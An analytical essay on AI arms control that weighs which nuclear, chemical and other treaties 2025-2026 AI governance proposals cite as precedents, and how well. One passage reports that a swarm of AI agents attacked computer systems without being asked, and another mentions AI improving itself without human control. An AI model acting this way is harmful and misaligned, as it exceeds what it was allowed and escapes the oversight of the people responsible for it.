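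Anthropic cites the INF Treaty in passing to show that the world has built verification systems for complex technologies before, then adds that such systems took decades to build and that AI does not allow so much time. Nuclear verification did develop slowly, with fifteen years between SALT I, which had no inspectors, and the INF Treaty, which did. Belfield accepts a similarly long path for AI and is encouraged that the first steps have already happened.

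Anthropic also explains that AI would be harder to police because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many other uses, and anyone who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. An agreement would have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. A ban on a class of missiles needed no such conditions because the parties intended it to last.

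Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reads the report as a proposal for AI arms control and thinks it understates the obstacles. Goldstein calls arms control history "an inadequate model for the future", a stronger claim than Anthropic's statement that AI is a harder case. Goldstein also notes that the report never mentions China, without which no worldwide pause is possible. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's use of the precedent, because the INF Treaty was between two governments that both wanted it, and nobody had yet shown that China's government wanted a pause.

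Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published alongside an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses aviation as its precedent for domestic regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes the framework as a testing system in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator. An aviation regulator certifies that aircraft are safe enough to use but does not limit their size, so it is a precedent for testing models rather than for capping them.

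In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress but not a halt. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Under the plan, companies would first give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

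The precedent for the evaluators is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. This is a good precedent for access because it shows that outsiders can watch a commercial firm from inside without running it. But a bank supervisor works under one country's law, so banking is not evidence that the United States and China would admit each other's evaluators, which is the last of the three steps. The INF Treaty is better evidence for that, and Anthropic had already cited it in June.

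*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation, including "speed limits" to keep AI from improving itself without human control. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei argues that the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips. This resembles half of the nonproliferation bargain, because the NPT gives countries that accept inspection access to the technology, while Amodei does not offer China chips in return for inspection.

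Anthropic has begun to limit the pace of its own AI development. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). It also postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Test bans and arsenal ceilings are poor precedents for a limit on speed. The 150-kiloton limit did not restrict how often a country tested, and an arsenal ceiling does not restrict how fast a country replaces its weapons. A yearly quota of tests would have been a closer precedent.

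OpenAI's proposal does involve a maximum. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026), quotes the proposal's two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. Neither principle refers to a treaty or any other precedent.

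The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester takes the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that came next, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and raises *e* to that average. If a model typically gives the right word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score.

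Perplexity, like the kiloton, measures a result, whereas FLOP measure the computation used in a training run. A limit on perplexity would remain just as strict if better algorithms let a developer reach it with a tenth of the computation. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty would therefore be a better precedent for OpenAI's limit than for MIRI's training cap.

Perplexity is a less consistent measure than energy, which has a fixed unit. A model's perplexity depends on which text the testers choose and on how the model divides it into pieces. A developer could also get a better score by training on the test text. There is also no known ratio between a drop in perplexity and an increase in danger.

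Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Landymore reports that Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew. But a limit that can rise still restrains a developer if someone else decides when the safeguards are good enough. The two principles leave open who would decide. OpenAI has separately said that it wants an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The IAEA would be an imperfect model for such a body because it cannot set binding limits.

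### Campaigners and policy analysts

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has argued for strict international limits since at least 2023 and has changed precedents several times. That year, Miotti and Wasil published a draft treaty that copied phrases and clauses from the NPT. Miotti (2025), *The AI Ban We Need*, appeared in TIME with satellite images of the ozone hole and a caption describing an existential threat that ended when the world quickly came together.

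By June 2026, nuclear precedents were in use again. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, proposes a "trust but verify" system similar to "how we have handled nuclear deterrence". Miotti compares the chip factories and data centres behind advanced AI to the large, mostly traceable industry that a nuclear weapon requires, but does not name a particular treaty.

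Deterrence is an odd example of verification, since it works by threatening retaliation and needs no inspectors. The INF Treaty would have been a much better example of "trust but verify", a phrase President Reagan made famous in connection with arms control. Deterrence is closer to another part of Miotti's plan, in which member countries would use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation to stop outsiders from developing superintelligence.

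Miotti also answers the complaint that Washington has no appetite for international cooperation. Miotti argues that people said the same about nuclear nonproliferation, and no country has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But 25 of those years passed before the NPT entered into force, and deterrence may explain much of the restraint since then. The example also involves states not using weapons they had built, whereas Miotti wants them never to build superintelligence. Several countries built nuclear weapons after 1970, and even one such failure might be fatal to a ban on superintelligence.

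Miotti (2026) repeated the demand in TIME that September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, which urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A few days earlier, the magazine had published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the international inspectorate for chemical weapons. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) place nuclear weapons alongside infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before. This broad comparison can reassure readers that international rules are possible, but it gives negotiators no specific model to follow.

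The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticizes Amodei's reliance on democratic countries. It argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, governance must extend beyond one coalition. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. It recommends drawing on decades of experience in arms control and nonproliferation because inspectors will have to work among states that distrust each other.

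Opponents of an agreement treat the same history as a warning. NIPP (2026), from the US National Institute for Public Policy, argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. It cites as precedents Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. The charge against the Soviet Union is too sweeping, since Baker's review of the missile treaties includes only one allegation of serious, secret cheating, which was against Russia in 2014.

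The current state of nuclear agreements also complicates their use as precedents. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START expired without a successor and that the NPT's review conference that year ended without an agreed document. It considers a return to the treaties of the superpower era unlikely because there are now three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes. It also suggests that international interest in AI safety has helped reduce some nuclear risks when traditional arms control could not.

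### Whether the limit predicts the precedent

The form of a limit does not determine which precedent a proposal cites. Proposals do not consistently pair training caps with test bans or chip limits with arsenal ceilings.

| Proposed limit | Source | Precedent | What the precedent supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Scher and colleagues | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | A number prevents disputes over wording |
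| Training cap | Miotti and Wasil | NPT | Wording for a treaty with many members |
| Conditions on importing chips | Belfield | NPT and IAEA | Access to technology can reward inspection |
| Ban on superintelligence | Miotti, 2025 | Repair of the ozone layer | The world can act quickly |
| Ban on superintelligence | Miotti, June 2026 | Nuclear deterrence and nonproliferation | Rivals can cooperate and check on each other |
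| Pause that rivals can verify | Anthropic | INF Treaty | Verification of a complex technology is possible |
| Slower progress | Amodei | Bank supervisors | Outsiders can work inside a company |

Two drafts with the same training cap of 10^24 FLOP use different nuclear treaties as precedents, and Miotti's essays cite different precedents for the same ban. The doubt an author wants to answer predicts the choice of precedent better than the proposed rule does. Authors turn to the NPT when they need many countries to join, to the INF Treaty when readers doubt that inspection can work, and to the ozone agreement when readers doubt that governments can act in time.

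The form of the limit does have some influence on the choice of precedent. Proposals for a slower pace start with companies at home, so domestic regulators are natural models for them. Test bans matter mainly to people who have to defend a particular numerical limit, and most of the 2026 proposals do not contain one. Miotti's ban on superintelligence does not specify an amount of computation, Anthropic's pause would apply at whatever level developers had reached, and OpenAI's two principles leave the thresholds unspecified.

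## Objections to arguing from selected treaties

### Successes cited and failures left out

An author who picks a treaty to settle one doubt has little reason to mention what later went wrong with it. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty for its lists of warships and the number of ships it required navies to scrap, but do not mention that Japan gave notice in 1934 and that the treaty lapsed two years later. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention for its review conferences but leave out the Soviet Union's secret breach. They do acknowledge, in footnotes, that four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT and that the INF Treaty collapsed although it had no end date.

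In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) openly explain why they rely mainly on nuclear precedents. They say that the dangers are comparable in scale, that AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence, and that no other field has so long a record of rival superpowers successfully verifying agreements. They write that other frameworks "would fragment our argument". This is reasonable in a short paper, but a field chosen for its successes can't show how often arms control succeeds. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, calls the whole debate "sometimes too narrow or overly selective".

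A larger sample of treaties should be a better guide than a few selected ones. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 about 60 researchers, students and arms control professionals spent two days working out what the data might mean for AI. The resulting studies are short and give little detail about their methods.

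In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the top level, an independent body has the right to check what states report. At the next, states report on themselves and nobody checks. Below that, they can only raise concerns with one another, and at the bottom there is no oversight. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements are at the bottom, more than at any other level. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

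These figures count against presenting START I as typical of arms control, but the coding is loose. Wan and colleagues give SALT, the INF Treaty and START as examples of independent inspection, but SALT I had no inspectors, and under the other two each side inspected its rival. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used the same database to study 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. "Independent" therefore seems to mean only that someone other than the inspected state did the checking.

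The zero for the 2000s is doubtful too. In 2006 five Central Asian states signed a treaty to keep their region free of nuclear weapons, which requires them to accept inspections under the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Dozens of other countries brought the protocol into force in the same decade. A count of new treaties misses this growth in inspections under existing ones. The decline is probably real for agreements between the great powers, which matter most for AI, but inspection did not decline everywhere.

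If the two teams used the same category, about half of the 33 verified treaties date from the 1990s. Wan and colleagues give a political explanation for this cluster, which is that strong verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides are highly vulnerable, and in their view that moment has passed.

A third team, Wan, Miars and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Trust but Quantify*, they scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification, using six features that included the number of checking methods, how far inspectors could go, and whether a state could delay or refuse an inspection. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than treaties on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. START I scored highest, at 58.7. The team thinks the American and Soviet treaties scored well because each side had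 the same incentive and power to demand inspections of the other.

The scores depend on weights the team chose, though users of its online tool can change them. Some results look odd, such as the Antarctic Treaty's score of only 17.4, even though the treaty lets members' observers visit any station at any time. The political explanation for the exceptions is also the team's interpretation, since the score does not measure political conditions.

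None of these studies can show how likely an AI agreement is, because the database contains only agreements that states concluded. Without failed attempts such as the Baruch plan, nobody can calculate a success rate. Schwab, who took part in the same event, narrowed the selection further, keeping only agreements since 1963 on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons that the United States, Russia or China had signed. This excludes the treaties that all three refused to join, although the restriction makes sense for AI because no training cap would work without the United States and China.

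Wan and colleagues recommend the Convention on Cluster Munitions as the model for autonomous weapons. In 2007 a group of states, tired of vetoes in the usual forum, began separate talks on cluster munitions. They agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and let campaign groups take part. The convention has 111 members, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Such a convention can stigmatise a weapon, but it could not cap training runs, because the countries most likely to stay out have the largest data centres.

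The best reply to the charge of selection is that one example is enough to show that something is possible. START I shows that rivals can agree to strict verification, and fifty agreements without oversight do not change that. Advocates go wrong when they move from "possible" to "likely". The wider record suggests that strict verification between rivals depends on unusual political conditions, so an advocate who cites START I also has to argue that the United States and China are in such conditions, or soon could be.

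### Agreement without proof of success

Scher and colleagues mostly keep to their own rule that a precedent shows a plan is feasible, not that it will work. They credit the NPT with slowing, but not stopping, the spread of nuclear weapons, and they admit that sanctions failed to halt North Korea's weapons programme.

The best-known lapse by Scher and colleagues is their claim about the effect of the 150-kiloton limit, which historians of the period could dispute. A smaller one concerns the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues write that it shows the potential of incentives for keeping experts away from forbidden research. The center's founding shows that governments were willing to pay for such incentives, but the draft offers no evidence on whether the money kept anyone from selling their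 skills.

Some of their precedents do not even show that the proposed measures are feasible. The main example is challenge inspections, which the AI draft takes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member has requested one since the convention came into force in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to invoke such inspections when a great power protects the suspect, and under the AI draft the most likely suspects are great powers themselves. The convention shows that states will sign a clause allowing surprise visits to suspected sites, but the AI draft depends on their carrying out up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.

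Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual readings from a monitoring network, such as unexplained power use, should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. The idea is sensible but has no close precedent, and it would work only if the network could distinguish forbidden training from permitted use.

The precedents for enforcement have a different weakness, because one of them shows that states can be wrong about whether a weapons programme exists. Article XII of the draft would allow members to sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These cases show that states will use force to stop a weapons programme, but Iraq had no active nuclear weapons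 programme by 1998. An agreement that permits attacks on "credible evidence" needs to account for the risk of such a mistake.

A draft agreement assembled from many treaties may not be feasible as a whole, even if each provision is feasible on its own. If an agreement needs ten provisions, and governments have an independent 90 percent chance of accepting each one, the chance that they accept all ten is only about 35 percent. No past treaty combined a cap on activity, a register of privately owned equipment, a ban on research and a right to attack violators.

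The decisions would be linked, however. Leaders who feared superintelligence enough to accept the training cap would probably accept much of the rest, while leaders without that fear would reject nearly all of it. The draft's prospects depend far more on that fear than on how many of its clauses have precedents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

The general objection also has a good answer. Nobody can prove in advance that a new kind of treaty will work, but the same is true of its alternatives, including a race to build superintelligence safely. Readers can judge the draft's AI-specific arguments without deciding what START I achieved.

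### Treaties that have lapsed

New START's text allowed ten years and one extension of up to five, and both had run out by 5 February 2026. According to an article published six months later in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast from the week of the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

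Those six months passed without a successor. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, as saying in late September that negotiations should have begun "yesterday". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) describes a symbolic declaration, released when the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, that nuclear war must never be fought. The declaration promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and the leaders announced no arms control talks.

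The United States wants China in the next nuclear arms agreement, but China has less reason to accept limits. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. No arsenal ceiling or test ban in force has ever bound China. This is a gap in the precedents for AI, because an AI agreement needs China, and START I and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty show only what the United States could agree with Moscow.

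China might find a training cap easier to accept than a nuclear ceiling, though the United States might find it harder. A ceiling on warheads would require China, which has the smallest arsenal of the three powers, to open that arsenal to inspection while its rivals kept far more weapons. A training cap set well below current practice would bring China and the United States down to the same level, and Scher and colleagues accept that their draft gives up the American lead.

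The test bans have lasted better than the arsenal ceilings. The partial ban of 1963 and the 150-kiloton limit are both still in force. The comprehensive ban has not entered into force, thirty years after President Clinton signed it. He used the pen with which Kennedy had signed the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Negotiators at the disarmament conference in Geneva had failed to reach the required unanimity, so supporters took the text to a vote in the UN General Assembly. The vote bypassed the objectors without persuading them, and the treaty still needs some of them to ratify it.

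The informal halt to testing is now under strain. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume tests, and President Trump accused Russia and China of already conducting them, which both deny. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) blames the current American administration's approach for putting the moratorium in question. *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, a physicians' campaign against nuclear war, maintains that every signatory is complying with the ban, though no one outside the governments concerned can know this.

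The dispute is about explosions too small or too well muffled to identify easily. A bomb set off in a large underground cavity shakes the surrounding rock much less than one packed tightly into the ground, an effect called decoupling. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used conventional explosives to help make such tests easier to detect, because China is alleged to be conducting them. Even if the allegation is true, the nuclear powers have not returned to the large tests of the Cold War.

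These objections help show how long limits between rivals last, but they don't refute the claim that rivals can agree on them. The table lists some of the scores from *Trust but Quantify* alongside what has happened to each agreement since.

| Agreement | Verification score | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.8 | Expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
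| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 | The United States withdrew in 2018, and the deal later collapsed |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | In force since 1975 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | In force since 1961 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 | In force since 1972 |

The agreements with the strictest verification have ended or lost their most important members, while those with the weakest are still in force. Strict inspection probably did not cause the former to break down. States insist on inspectors when the stakes are high, and they are also quicker to leave such agreements when relations worsen. They have less reason to leave a treaty that requires little of them. McNamara points out that the NPT has lasted longer than many of the bilateral treaties, so a treaty with serious obligations can last, at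 least where most members renounced something they did not have.

START I and New START each lasted 15 years, and the INF Treaty lasted 31. Scher and colleagues think the agreement they propose may be necessary for decades. A 15-year agreement could still be worth having if researchers used the time well, but the precedents don't guarantee a second term. New START took effect about 14 months after START I expired because the two governments were already negotiating it. New START expired ten months ago, and the two governments have not begun negotiating a successor.

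Ending an AI agreement would also be more dangerous than ending a nuclear one, because a country that had kept its chips could exceed the old cap the same day. The draft therefore has no expiry date and makes leaving very hard. A state must give 12 months' notice and spend that year surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Afterwards, other members may still attack its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. Nuclear treaties are mostly examples of what to avoid when trying to keep a powerful member from leaving. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

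### Agreement before a disaster

Governments will not give up much to avoid a danger they doubt. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describe nuclear governance as a response to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and note that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths". McNamara reports that some experts see little hard evidence that AI threatens human existence and think the nuclear parallel distracts from more realistic dangers, such as malfunctions in the AI that runs infrastructure.

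The first negotiations after Hiroshima collapsed in 1946 without an agreement. The first test ban came 18 years after the bombing, the NPT 25 years after it and the first arsenal ceiling 27. The Bikini accident of 1954, which destroyed no city, set off the campaign for a test ban. So an AI accident well short of a catastrophe might be enough to start serious negotiations. But the test ban was not signed until nine years after Bikini, and there may be less time to reach an agreement on AI.

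States have sometimes acted before any harm occurred. The Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties kept nuclear weapons out of places where nobody had yet put them, and Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend the Outer Space Treaty as a model. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits using or transferring them, though they admit that it does not stop anyone from developing them.

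The bans adopted before a disaster asked states to give up options that few of them valued, and two of these, the Antarctic and Seabed treaties, have some of the lowest verification scores in the Uppsala study. A cap on AI training would restrain one of the world's most valuable industries and put foreign inspectors inside its data centres. There is good precedent for banning something before a disaster, and for limits that require sacrifices and close inspection, but hardly any for combining the two.

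Critics of the large treaties have proposed measures that require less agreement about the danger. Klyman and Piliero prefer rules on conduct to limits on technology. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies promised to keep their distance and to announce dangerous manoeuvres. States could similarly announce the start of large training runs. Scher and colleagues include the same measure in the second of six stages, which lead up to their full agreement and continue beyond it, so the two approaches are compatible until states have to move from notification to limits.

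McNamara suggests another way to begin, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps inviting the others to match it. Kennedy did something like this in June 1963, less than two months before the partial ban, when he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. McNamara thinks the European Union is most likely to try it with AI. But Kennedy's offer mattered because the United States was a leading tester. A European pause would put little pressure on countries already ahead in AI.

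An online critic of an AI treaty, writing shortly before the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025, argued that the nuclear comparison fails for three more fundamental reasons. Engineers do not build a nuclear weapon by accident while working on something else, but nobody knows at what point AI development becomes dangerous. Nuclear weapons have almost no commercial value, whereas companies expect enormous profits from advanced AI. The great powers already had nuclear weapons when they set out to stop others from getting them, so they gave up little under the NPT.

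The critic argues that cheating on an arsenal ceiling brings a greater advantage when the limit is stricter. If two countries agree on 1,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 1,800, the balance between them barely changes. If they agree on zero and one builds 800, it may be able to dominate the other. This helps explain why American and Russian ceilings were always high. An agreement that allows no superintelligence is like the zero-warhead case, so the success of START I is weak evidence that such an agreement would hold.

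A supporter of an AI treaty agreed that this was a real difficulty but disputed some of the other objections. The supporter argued that the great powers would still share an interest in keeping smaller countries from building dangerous AI. Anyone who built it illegally would have to profit from it in secret, which would weaken the commercial motive, and a legal threshold can be useful even if it is arbitrary. The supporter accepted that an AI treaty would be harder to enforce than the nuclear ones, but thought that buying time would be enough.

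The draft uses a legal presumption to get around the lack of a clear line where AI development becomes dangerous. Under Article II, development that exceeds the training limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Inspectors would only need to identify a breach of the limits, but the limits might still be too high.

Leaders would see cheating as suicidal if they believed, as Scher and colleagues do, that a superintelligence would kill its builders too. If they thought they could control it, the zero-warhead comparison would hold exactly. In that sense the missing demonstration is the most serious objection, because it affects both whether states would sign and whether they would comply.

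### Errors in describing precedents

Precedents are less persuasive when writers get them wrong. Both supporters and critics of AI treaties make such mistakes, but some matter much more than others. A simple way to judge a mistake's importance is to correct it and see whether the argument changes.

| Statement | Correction | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: the Executive Council resembles the "NPT's Board of Governors" | The board belongs to the IAEA | None |
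| Scher and colleagues: challenge inspections are in "Part IX" of the Chemical Weapons Convention | They are in Article IX, with details in Part X of an annex | None |
| Scher and colleagues: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is "still in force" | Congress rewrote the law in 1954 and kept the secrecy rule | None |
| McNamara: Russia withdrew from the comprehensive test ban in 2023 | Russia revoked its ratification but is still a signatory | Exaggerates the decay of test bans |
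| Klyman and Piliero: reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose | France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations | Exaggerates the contrast with AI |

Scher and colleagues made minor slips in the table. They name the IAEA's board correctly in their commentary on Article IX, and nothing in the draft depends on which treaty the board belongs to.

Klyman and Piliero's more important mistake is about reprocessing. The same plant can separate plutonium for a reactor or for a bomb, which is one reason the IAEA has to keep inspectors at civilian sites. Nuclear technology is therefore more like AI than they allow when they argue that it has a hard line between peaceful and military use and that AI has none. They are still right that AI has nothing as measurable as the enrichment level of uranium.

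Fujimoto and Benz wrongly count a form of deterrence as arms control. They define arms control for military AI as diplomatic frameworks that limit it, then give as a prominent example "mutual assured AI malfunction", the idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating AI. That requires no agreement. Miotti makes the same mistake in appealing to nuclear deterrence as a model of verification. Both fail to distinguish restraint that states have negotiated from restraint that rests on threats, and the cited treaties are evidence only for negotiated restraint.

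Correcting an error can also help the case for a treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses in the Uppsala data that forbid states to interfere with one another's national technical means, such as satellites and other remote sensors. All ten were in bilateral treaties, so they concluded that such protection would be new in a multilateral AI treaty. But Scher and colleagues point out that the comprehensive test ban, a multilateral treaty, has similar language in its Article IV. Negotiators who wanted this protection in a worldwide AI agreement could copy the language from a treaty that China has already signed.
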